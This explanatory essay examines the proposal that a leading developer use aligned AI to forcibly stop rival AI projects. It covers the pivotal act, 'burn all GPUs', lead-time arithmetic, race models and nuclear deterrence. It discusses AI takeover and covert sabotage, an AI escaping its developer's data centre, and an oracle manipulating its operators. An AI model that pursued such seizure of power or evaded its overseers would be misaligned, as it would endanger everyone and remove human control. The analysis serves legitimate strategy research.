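# Using aligned AI to stop others from building unaligned AI

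## What is the proposal, and why would enforcement need an AI?

Some AI safety researchers think that the first group to build a very capable and safe AI should use it, or the head start that comes with it, to keep everyone else from building a dangerous one. They worry that one developer's caution won't stop another from building an unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do, and possibly much more. Suppose a careful company spends an extra year on safety and builds an AGI that does what its owners want and harms nobody. Other companies and governments meanwhile keep buying chips and reading the published research. Some months later one of them, in more of a hurry, finishes a similarly powerful system that does not do what its owners want. That system then causes the disaster the careful company had worked to prevent.

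Building a safe AI does not stop someone else from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He wrote that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger call aligning an AI a "local" solution because it governs one system. They use "global" only for measures that leave no dangerous AI anywhere on Earth. They argue that a local solution changes history only if something spreads it to the rest of the world, such as an international agreement or the first AI becoming the world's only power.

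### The terms

In this debate, an *aligned* AI reliably does what the people responsible for it intend, at least for the task they give it. It need not be perfectly benevolent. Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that completed one world-changing engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that. An *unaligned* AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and is capable enough to do great harm in pursuing them. Ordinary errors, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong, do not make an AI unaligned in this sense.

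A *capability-restricted* AI is one that its developers keep narrow, give little autonomy or surround with safeguards so that it is safer to run. Restriction and alignment are separate properties, but people confuse them. When MIRI recommended that developers aim for a "minimal aligned AGI", some readers thought this meant doing the least alignment work they could get away with. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that "minimal" referred to the system's capabilities, since every extra capability is one more thing to align. He added that developers should still engineer the system to fail safely if it turned out much smarter than planned.

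*Denial*, which arms controllers would call nonproliferation, means keeping dangerous AI out of other people's hands. The alternative, defence, lets others have the technology and tries to make the world sturdy enough to survive it. The case for denial rests largely on doubts about defence. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd imagines a world in which alignment has worked and many people own an obedient AGI. Even if network security improves a great deal, an owner with bad intentions could tell his AGI to hide, build factories out of sight, improve itself and try new weapons until one works. Herd thinks whoever attacks first probably wins. The danger in this scenario comes from a malicious owner whose AI is aligned and obeys him. An *enforcer*, meaning the AI and the people who direct it, would therefore have to worry about who owns an AGI as well as how well its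 makers built it.

The *acute risk period* is MIRI's term for the time when some actor could cause a global catastrophe with AI and nothing reliably prevents it. The period ends when something reliably stops unsafe AGIs, which the arrival of a safe AGI does not do by itself. Yudkowsky uses *pivotal act* for a single large action that would end the period, usually with the help of powerful AI.

MIRI (2017) argued for using an AI in the strategy notes to a fundraising appeal, reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. It held that humanity needs a long stable period to work out what it wants, because people who make irreversible choices in a hurry will probably make them badly. That period can't begin until the acute risk period ends, which requires some technology that reduces the risk. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do this. It therefore thought the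 most plausible way things might go well was for an early AGI to carry out "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks", enough to end the acute risk period, though it said that less likely routes also deserved some of the world's effort. The argument depends heavily on AGI arriving first. If some other means of stopping dangerous projects came earlier, or already existed, the argument for an AI enforcer would lose most of its force.

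### Why people might not manage it alone

Yudkowsky argues that if the leading developers all held back from building AGI, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. Graphics chips (GPUs), which developers use to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them. As chips and algorithms improve, building something dangerous takes a smaller share of the world's computing power, so weaker actors become able to do it. He reckons that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to.

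The figures of two years and five actors come with no derivation and are best treated as a guess. The direction of the trend is easier to defend than its speed. But the speed matters a great deal in deciding whether people need an AI enforcer, because restraint that gains thirty years is different from restraint that gains two.

A decade earlier, Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, reached a similar conclusion about technology in general in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He argued that halting technical progress is impractical, that individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less and less money and skill, and that people will become steadily worse at monitoring for it. He thought regulators were too slow to keep up. He also did not expect other countries to follow if one held back. If the United States stopped work on AI, he wrote, China and Russia would most likely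 see an opportunity. He conceded that none of these premises was certain. The premise about monitoring leads to an AI enforcer in particular, because if human monitors cannot keep pace, a faster monitor is the natural remedy.

Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. The other developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as whoever would try to stop them. If people could stop them unaided, they could do it today. Since they cannot, he thinks people must rely on an AI that can do things they could not have worked out for themselves. He concludes that there is no *weak pivotal act*, meaning a pivotal act that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform.

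Denial is meant to spare the world a contest with dangerous AI. The central difficulty is that if reliable denial takes an AI superior to anything the forbidden projects have, someone must first build, switch on and trust roughly the sort of machine that denial is meant to prevent. Yudkowsky accepts this openly. He says that an AGI doing something pivotal would be able to kill everybody, and he compares it to a nuclear core that melts down unless its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. This would move the risk from many projects to one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how far one trusts the people running that project and how well the first alignment effort worked.

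An enforcer needs a *lead*, the time between when it reaches a given capability and when the next actor does. The lead also depends on enforcement, because it lasts only while the enforcer can stop others from catching up. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, noted that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its superiority to do this. An enforcer that starts early can protect its lead this way, but one that starts late faces rivals of its own strength and the contest it hoped to avoid.

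A commenter on Herd's essay questioned the same point. Herd had said that the first to attack would probably win and also that a pivotal act would be hard. The commenter thought these could not both be true, since whatever lets a first attack succeed would also let a pivotal act succeed. Herd largely conceded, but he still worried that the wrong person would use the capability. He wrote that decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, while someone more selfish may not. If he is right, conquest is feasible whenever enforcement is, and the outcome depends on who acts first.

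### Could governments do it without an AI enforcer?

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch set out the argument for an enforcer in three steps. He agreed with the first, that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care. He also agreed with the second, that if the first group to build AGI makes a safe one but allows other projects to run, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually, though he wanted to change "the group allows" to "the world allows". The third step concludes that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware, which Critch said does not follow.

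Most of Critch's objection is in his small edit to the second step. If reckless projects happen because the world allows them, the world can stop allowing them. Critch expects a company on the way to AGI to develop other startling capabilities first. It can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed such things possible, and those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation. The argument's premises don't require one company to do all the work by force at the last minute. Critch thinks humanity should have tools for forcibly shutting down hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AGI developers being the people who plan to build them.

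Governments would also have something physical to control. Turchin and Denkenberger single out chip factories among the scarce inputs to AI. They counted around 200 worldwide, each costing billions of dollars. Closing them would stop the production of new computers, but the two acknowledge that this would act slowly and indirectly, because the world probably already has enough computers, especially graphics cards, to create AI. Large data centres are a better target, since there are only thousands of them and Turchin and Denkenberger doubted that home computers off the network could support AI. They thought any such measure would need a global authority with close to the powers of a world government, and they expected no support for one without a spectacular AI accident.

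*AGI Ruin* treats a general halt as a delay, but *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that a successful one would be dangerous, because a global government strong enough to enforce it would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny. This objection is serious, but it hardly favours an AI enforcer, which would concentrate at least as much power, probably in fewer hands. Bostrom observed more generally in 2005 that if a single world authority goes bad, there are no other states to overtake it, take in its emigrants or intervene, as there are when one state among many does.

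The two routes are also less separate than the dispute suggests. Goertzel, answering the complaint that his AI would require a world government, admitted that it sort of would, because either one party would have to install it without asking anyone or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more than they do now. Herd hopes that the first people to control AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium, promise to share the benefits so that other governments sign up, and use their AGI to enforce the deal with as little force as possible. An AI might make monitoring cheaper or sabotage easier, but having one does not settle who has the right to give the orders. Members of a treaty would still need a way to find hidden projects, which might be hard without AI.

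MIRI has since moved somewhat toward working through governments. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), it wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research, and that it wanted to raise the chance of an international agreement among the major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. This does not refute its 2017 reasoning, which relied on an AGI-empowered project, since an organisation can change its priorities because one route has become more promising or another less so.

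### Where the idea came from

Bostrom's 2005 paper, based on remarks he first published in 2002, described a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In 2011, Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman AI with worldwide surveillance that would hold back dangerous technology for up to 200 years while people worked out what to do next. With his idea of a *pivotal act*, Yudkowsky argued that AI developers must align a system strong enough to stop everyone else from building unaligned AI. Critch replied in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that many states and companies could each bring about part of the same change, which he called a *pivotal process*.

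The term "pivotal act" spread more slowly than the idea. The post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* gives a personal recollection of the term being discussed only from 2020, and more widely after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021. It complains that most people picked up the meaning from context. Yudkowsky's original definition covered any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, and he warned against stretching it to things that are merely helpful. In *AGI Ruin* he uses the term more narrowly, for the act that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI.

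By 2022, Critch had met at least a dozen people who said seriously that AGI labs should shut down other labs by force, and more who joked about it in ways he found hard to interpret. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to agree, but his impression from conversations that year is poor evidence of what they think now. As of early October 2026, no developer or government has announced running an AI enforcer, and nobody has publicly shown that one exists.

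## How large a lead would the enforcer need?

An enforcer has to do two things before the next developer reaches dangerous AI. It must make its own AI safe enough to use, and it must find and stop every rival project. Call the months of safety work *S*, the months of finding and stopping *E*, and the lead *L*. The plan can work only if

*S* + *E* < *L*

Suppose a developer is twelve months ahead and needs seven months to make its AI safe and then four to stop everyone else, which leaves one month to spare. If the safety work overruns by six weeks, another developer finishes building its AI before it can be stopped.

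This timing condition is a little too strict, because rivals will not all finish on the same day. The enforcer could go after the closest one first and take longer over the rest. But the condition also assumes that the enforcer knows *L*. The enforcer can't predict when an undiscovered project will finish, and rivals may bluff about their progress. In 1947, two years before the first Soviet test, Soviet officials claimed that the secret of the atomic bomb was no longer a secret.

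Even after meeting the condition, the enforcer would have to keep stopping newcomers, probably more of them as training gets cheaper.

### A worked example

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete by itself, measured by how long they take a person, has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. If the doubling time is *d* months, a developer with a lead of *L* months has AI that can complete tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as its rival's can. With a four-month doubling time, a four-month lead makes the tasks twice as long and a twelve-month lead makes them eight times as long. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half in 2025, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours, eight times as long.

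Now subtract the safety work. Assume the leader freezes its AI's capability while making it safe, and its rival carries on at the usual pace. The leader's remaining advantage in task length is then:

| Lead at the start | No safety work | 3 months of safety work | 6 months of safety work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.2 times | 0.7 times (behind) |
| 12 months | 8 times | 4.8 times | 2.8 times |
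| 24 months | 64 times | 38 times | 23 times |

When progress is faster, each month of lead gives the leader a larger advantage, and each month spent on caution gives up more of it. Six months of safety work would shrink the leader's advantage by a factor of 1.8 at the old doubling time of seven months, and by a factor of 2.8 at a doubling time of four months.

The freeze is a pessimistic assumption, since a developer could do much of its safety work while the next model trains. The assumed growth rate may be optimistic. Anthropic concedes that its exponential curves may flatten into S-curves, though it thinks this unlikely. The measure is also a poor guide to enforcement because it records the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, and an operator trying to shut down every dangerous project on Earth would want a much higher success rate. The trend looks the same at 80% reliability,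 but nobody knows how much an eightfold advantage in task length would help against a rival that is defending itself.

### Time, capability and hardware

People use "lead" to mean at least three things. The lead discussed so far is a lead in time. A lead in capability is how much better the front-runner's AI is today. A lead in hardware is a larger or better stock of chips for training and running AI.

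The timing condition counts months because enforcement takes time. A wide capability gap shortens *E*, because the enforcer's AI has to beat defences that rivals' own AIs may be helping to run. More hardware can increase both the lead in months and the capability gap. A developer with more chips can run more copies of the same AI. If AI systems come to design their own successors, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend on the supply of computing power and on how fast those systems find more efficient algorithms. A hardware lead also survives theft better than the other two leads, because somebody who steals a model still needs chips to run it.

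A lead can be large by one measure and small by another. For example, a developer that is a year ahead in a stalled field has a long lead in time but almost none in capability.

Published estimates of today's gaps are vague. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a US defence think tank, judged in July 2026 that China was behind in several critical areas, above all in foundation models (the large general-purpose systems on which developers build products) and in the hardware to run them. It did not estimate how far behind. NIPP also concluded that a country that is behind has something to gain if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

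The gap between companies is probably shorter. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote that private developers' decisions were shifting the competitive balance over weeks and months rather than years. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House published in September 2025. If he is right, the top row of the table applies to a company acting alone, and three months of safety work would use up most of its lead.

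The size of *L* therefore depends on who the enforcer is. A company has to stay ahead of its domestic competitors, whereas a government that controlled all its domestic developers would only have to stay ahead of foreign ones, which might give it much more time. This favours enforcement by states, apart from the question of who has the right to do it.

### How a race eats into safety

So far *S* has been a fixed number of months, as if engineering alone determined it, but a developer with a competitor close behind may shorten it. Shulman and Armstrong (2011), in a summary of their work on AI arms races, suggested that the powers with the most optimistic or cavalier attitudes to risk would be more likely to take the lead. If they are right, the developer in a position to enforce may well be the one that did the least safety work.

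*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

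A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own.

The case most relevant to leads is the one in which every team can see every other team's capability. Let *Δ* be the gap in capability between the best team and the runner-up, *s* the leader's safety, and *e* the enmity between teams. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, which would give it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without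 making it better for the runner-up to overtake. If *e* is 1 and the gap is 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. The leader can be completely safe only when the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

The formulas also give the overall chance of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will turn out to be. With maximum enmity and *μ* set at 2, so that differences in capability can outweigh differences in caution, they work out as follows:

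| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, knowing more about capabilities generally increases the danger. Teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When all capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if another team is close behind. Public information is generally the more dangerous of these two cases, but it can be safer if enmity is low and capability counts for little.

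Extra teams raise the danger whenever capabilities are wholly unknown or wholly public. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters enough, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the two-team figures of 33% and 42% to 19% and 23%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust.

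AI developers publish their test scores, so the real race is probably closer to the public case than to the others. Sarah Kreps, in the collection from RAND and Perry World House, takes nearly the opposite view of openness. She thinks the main danger is a long, murky period in which states misjudge one another, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. She is worried about wars that start by miscalculation, while the model is about developers who skimp on precautions. Both could be right, in which case openness would make such wars less likely but lead developers to take fewer precautions.

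The model is deliberately simple. The paper lists things it leaves out, such as uncertain information, teams that dislike some rivals more than others, and a race that unfolds over time. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the model, readers proposed adding a government regulator and pointed out that a team needs some safety just to make an AI that works. Nobody knows the real values of *μ* or *e*, so the percentages are not forecasts.

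For an enforcer, the model's most important omission is what happens after somebody builds the first AI. The game ends there, and if the winner's AI is safe, the model treats the danger as over. It leaves out the careless developer who finishes six months later, who is the reason to want an enforcer. The model can show why *S* might come out too small, but it doesn't include *E*.

### Would a lead turn into power?

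How long *E* takes depends on how far the front-runner can overpower everyone else. A position strong enough for complete world domination is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term that Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decisive strategic advantage*, notes that what counts as one depends on the period, since weapons that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 would not do it now. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because a ruler also has to withstand later attacks.

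An enforcer needs less than this in one way, because it only has to stop certain AI projects, not run everybody's affairs. But if a nuclear-armed government wants one of those projects, stopping the project openly means overruling a great power on something it may regard as vital, which comes close to domination.

The argument that a small lead would be enough depends on AI speeding up AI research. According to one reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom held that a system that reached strong superintelligence months before any other might have time to deal with its potential challengers. Shulman and Armstrong doubted that any single generation of technology would be decisive against the one before it. But they argued that a state whose AIs were designing better AIs might pass through many generations while a rival was still only a few months behind. They thought such a lead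 could let the state safely disarm even a nuclear-armed opponent, then enforce safety rules on everyone and "go slow" on the steps that followed.

Suppose the front-runner automates its research six months before anyone else and then works ten times faster. In those six months it makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. A six-month lead in time therefore gives it a very large lead in capability.

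Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that a decisive lead need not come from a sudden leap. He argued that if growth during the rise of AI is 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years might be decisive. That implies a lead of about thirty years would have been enough in the Industrial Revolution. He later wrote that the argument "made a big mistake", so the range deserves little weight. One difficulty is that faster growth may also shorten leads. If everyone moves ten times as fast, a rival who would have caught up in ten years may do it in one.

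A leader could also use its superiority to hold rivals back, as Bostrom noted in 2005. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the leader could meanwhile build up its economy, industry and finally its armed forces. In the timing condition, *L* would grow while the enforcer worked.

There is some evidence that AI is speeding up research, mostly from a company measuring itself. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also found that human code review had become a bottleneck because AI was writing so much code. This illustrates Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole.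 If AI did nine-tenths of the research 50 times faster and people did the last tenth at the old pace, research overall would be about 8.5 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI would only raise that to ten.

*S* also covers human review. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, sets out to assess the views of commentators who expect change too fast for extensive human deliberation or supervision. An enforcer that removed people from its research to widen its lead would also remove them from its safety work, unless it already trusted its AIs to check one another.

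### Factories, nuclear weapons and copying

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* essays (2024), former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. He noted that the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones, with technology that was better but not godlike. But the coalition had already built its better tanks, sensors and aircraft, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

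Designs have to become hardware before they can win a war. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the RAND and Perry World House collection, argues that even if an AGI had a brilliant idea for drone swarms, somebody would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small questions about production and train a military to use the drones. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly cautions that comparisons with the atomic bomb may exaggerate how quickly superintelligence would have an effect. Even Anthropic, which expects AI to speed up a great deal, writes that AI able to improve itself would not immediately change how industrial production happens.

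Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. Fearon points out that a state with a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces able to retaliate after an attack, can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The United States has a vastly larger economy than North Korea and thousands more warheads, yet it has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme. This example is closer to an AI enforcer's situation than any tank battle, because a much stronger power was trying to stop a small state from developing a forbidden technology.

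To escape this, an AGI would have to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces in one blow or build a near-perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attack on submarines, mobile launchers and buried weapons would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. If it depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, they would all work only about 37% of the time. Planners would build in backups, but they could not test those together either. A state that feared better missile defences could smuggle bombs into its enemy's territory or hide them on the seabed. Fearon makes an exception for something like targeted mind control, though he regards it as fanciful.

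Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, reached a similar view in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. They argued that even a first strike that was 95% effective would leave five warheads in every hundred, and that few leaders would take that risk. They also pointed out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. According to Shulman and Armstrong, the first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The United States therefore had a four-year lead, far longer than any AI company is likely to get, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from catching up. Shulman and Armstrong argue that keeping a monopoly would cost far less in money and lives after an intelligence explosion. They may be right, but cost was only one reason the United States held back. Lalwani and Winter-Levy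 stress ethical and political restraint, which an enforcer would also have to overcome in itself.

AI might weaken deterrence by changing what weapons cost. Today, according to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, each dollar an attacker spends on missiles forces the defender to spend about ten. If AI automated most of the design and production of interceptors for one side only, that side might pay $100,000 for an interceptor while its enemy still paid $1 million for a missile. Building a shield would then make sense, but only if the lead lasted while the factories were built, which is in doubt. In the personal blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale takes the possibility seriously but still estimates two to five years between a sufficient AI lead and the point at which a state could break out of nuclear deterrence.

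Rivals can also copy the front-runner's work. Kokotajlo argued against the view that growth will spread among many projects through trade and theft, that others will always be only slightly less powerful than the front-runner, and that they will band together against it. Nuclear history supports part of that view. The Soviet bomb of 1949 owed a good deal to spies inside the Manhattan Project, and the British bomb to Britain's formal participation in it. If spies can steal each new model within three months of its completion, no amount of acceleration will give the front-runner a lead much longer than three months plus the time the thieves need to put the model to use. *L* therefore depends as much on security as on research.

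If Pimpale's estimate is roughly right, an enforcer that had to neutralise a great power's nuclear forces first would need an *E* of at least 24 months, before adding any time for safety. No developer is known to have a lead that long. The timing condition could then hold only if the enforcer kept its rivals from advancing for that whole time, which is what it was hoping to become strong enough to do.

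Covert methods might avoid the confrontation. In the same collection Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, observes that cyberattacks and sabotage may stay hidden, and that threats of retaliation work badly when the victim doesn't know whom to blame. An enforcer that relied on covert methods might need a lead of months instead of years, and much less than a decisive strategic advantage. But it would have to stay hidden while a nuclear-armed government's AI projects failed one after another, and some governments might strike before they were sure who was responsible.

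## What would a pivotal act demand of the AI?

An enforcer with a long enough lead must still use it to stop others from building unaligned AI. In Yudkowsky's version of the plan, the enforcer's AI does this by performing a pivotal act. How capable that AI must be depends on which actions count as pivotal.

### What counts

*Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, illustrates the billion-year definition by comparing AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a bad one, and dealing continues until an ace appears. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. A card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be pivotal either.

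Arbital draws this line strictly to keep people from stretching the term. Its example is a researcher who wants an AI safety grant to study how self-driving trucks will put drivers out of work. The researcher could argue that unemployment could slow economic growth, which could make countries more hostile and an AI arms race harder to avoid. Each step is plausible, but the study would be one small influence among thousands. Arbital reserves the term for events that change the outcome largely by themselves, so even curing cancer doesn't count.

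Until November 2021, the term "pivotal event" covered an AI wiping out humanity as well as an AI saving it. Someone who asked how hard the easiest pivotal act would be could therefore get two very different answers, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. The Arbital entry then changed, with Yudkowsky's agreement, so that the term covers only good events, and disasters became "existential catastrophes". Arbital's idea of an "advanced agent", an AI with enough ability to cause either, still covers both outcomes. This idea reflects a belief that the abilities needed to save the world are roughly the ones that could end it.

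People can still dispute what counts as a pivotal act. Arbital's list of candidates includes making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive, which would not directly stop anyone from building unaligned AI and so would not meet the narrower definition in *AGI Ruin*. It is also unclear how long the effect must last. Yudkowsky would not count destroying every chip factory as pivotal, because people would rebuild them within a generation. But somebody who expects AI to kill everyone within two years might reply that ten extra years would give alignment researchers at least five times as long.

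### Why "burn all GPUs"?

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the GPUs in the world, though he says he doesn't advocate it. The AI would have to design nanomachines, which are machines built on the scale of molecules, and send them into the open to destroy every GPU on Earth without damaging anything else. He thinks aligning an AI to do this would be needlessly hard. He offers it as "a mild overestimate" of the power an AI would need to keep anyone else from destroying the world in the following six months or three years. If it were not an overestimate, he adds, burning the GPUs would be the smallest act that worked and therefore the right thing to do.

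He also has a rhetorical reason for the example. He believes that every known pivotal act is outside the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable ideas. When somebody is outraged by the idea of burning GPUs, he can answer that he isn't proposing it. He has also defended the phrase for its bluntness, because vague language makes a plan to change the whole world by force sound less frightening.

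Researchers can use the example to test any method of making AI safe by asking whether developers could use that method to align a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky says that many clever proposals fail this test, either because they only work on systems too weak to do this or because they would not keep a system that strong under control.

The gauge is useful only if burning GPUs is a "mild" overestimate of the power needed. If an adequate act needed far less power, researchers who used the gauge would reject methods that were good enough. *AGI Ruin* doesn't name the smaller act that Yudkowsky would prefer, so readers can't check how large the overestimate is. Burning GPUs would also require an AI to invent a new technology, find the targets, tell them apart from everything else and overcome whoever defends them. An enforcer whose government could already seize a data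 centre might need help only with finding the targets.

Yudkowsky has used the strawberry task as a test that needs power similar to a pivotal act's. An AI must put two strawberries on a plate and then stop without having done anything else of importance. The strawberries must be identical at the level of cells, but need not be at the level of molecules. Copying a strawberry cell by cell would take biotechnology far beyond today's, so an AI that could do it could probably also make dangerous things. But the task threatens nobody and has a clear end, which separates the technical problem from the politics. A developer whose AI could reliably do it without side effects would have solved much of the alignment problem. The task is not itself a pivotal act, because the strawberries would not stop any other developer.

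Yudkowsky wants the first AGI to do no more than it must, because more power means more danger. Arbital's *Minimality principle*, which he last edited in 2017, recommends the least dangerous plan that prevents the next AGIs from destroying the world. Danger here depends on the kind of thinking the AI must do, so a plan that looks alarming but needs only narrow engineering could be better than a peaceful plan that needs broad strategic thought. Persuading every government to agree to a ban might be dangerous in this sense, because an AI that persuasive would have to understand people well enough to manipulate them.

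The same rule applies to the AI's own reasoning. If its developers think it is dangerous for the AI to search for strategies across every field at once, they should build it to search within one field most of the time. Wider searches would be rare, and each would need the operators' permission.

### A safe AI that changes nothing

An AI can be extremely safe and still be useless to an enforcer. Arbital's example is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its operators don't trust it, so they seal it off and let it do nothing but look for proofs of theorems they chose in advance. The proofs are in a formal language based on the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation of mathematics, and a program checks each one. A clever AI might find a way to influence the operators through the text of a proof, so they delete it unread after the check and learn only that the theorem is provable.

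The oracle gives about one bit of information per theorem, so it has almost no way to affect the world, but its operators also have almost nothing to use. Nobody has thought of theorems that would stop other people from building a dangerous AI if we knew they were provable. Progress in mathematics might eventually help alignment research, but that is the grant applicant's kind of argument again. An entry called *Pivotal act* on a separate wiki gives the same example and specifies that the AI doesn't explain its results to people. Explanations would make the oracle more useful, but they would also let it influence people in ways its operators had prevented.

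Arbital allows that someone may find a brilliant use for the oracle, in which case MIRI would make it a research priority. Until then, the oracle illustrates what Yudkowsky calls the safe-but-useless tradeoff.

### The argument that no weak AI could do it

Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts depends on the idea of a *passively safe* system, one that is safe because it is too weak to do great harm whatever its goals. It comes down to four premises:

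1. Soon after one developer can build an AI that could destroy the world, others will be able to as well.
2. Preventing all of them from doing so takes a great deal of power.
3. An AI with that much power is not passively safe.
4. If people could stop the others without such an AI, they could do it now, and they can't.

If all four claims are true, no AI is both weak enough to be passively safe and strong enough to perform a pivotal act, so an enforcer would have to align a dangerous system before using it.

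The argument assumes that other developers will catch up and that at least one of them will build an unaligned AI. Few people in this debate doubt that the technology will spread, though the speed is uncertain. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* supports the second assumption by arguing that the least informed and least safety-conscious developers are likely to build systems with dangerous incentives. If each new project independently had a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be about 77% for five projects and 36% for twenty. Projects that used the same well-tested safety methods would not be independent, though, and their odds could be much better. The second assumption is therefore weaker if alignment becomes easy enough for careless developers to adopt.

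Stopping others from building unaligned AI takes great power, but that power doesn't have to come from the AI. Governments already have police, courts, armies and control over electricity supplies. A fairly weak AI that found hidden data centres for a powerful government would add little power of its own, but the two together might be enough. Arbital's list treats a world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technology as a borderline case. If such a government came about through ordinary politics, it might do most of what an enforcer would do without any AI performing a pivotal act.

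Yudkowsky argues that an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act would not be passively safe, mainly because abilities generalise. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because what it learns from red cars also works on blue ones. An AI that could design nanomachines to destroy GPUs could design them to destroy other things. An AI that could break into rivals' well-defended data centres could probably also break out of its own developer's.

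He also argues that the AI couldn't practise the pivotal act itself. Developers usually make an AI reliable by letting it try a task many times and correcting its mistakes, but they can't let it fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, because people would notice the first few attempts. The AI would have to learn from safer and cheaper tasks and carry its skill over to a very different one. Its good behaviour would have to carry over too, and the developers wouldn't find out whether it had until a failure could be fatal.

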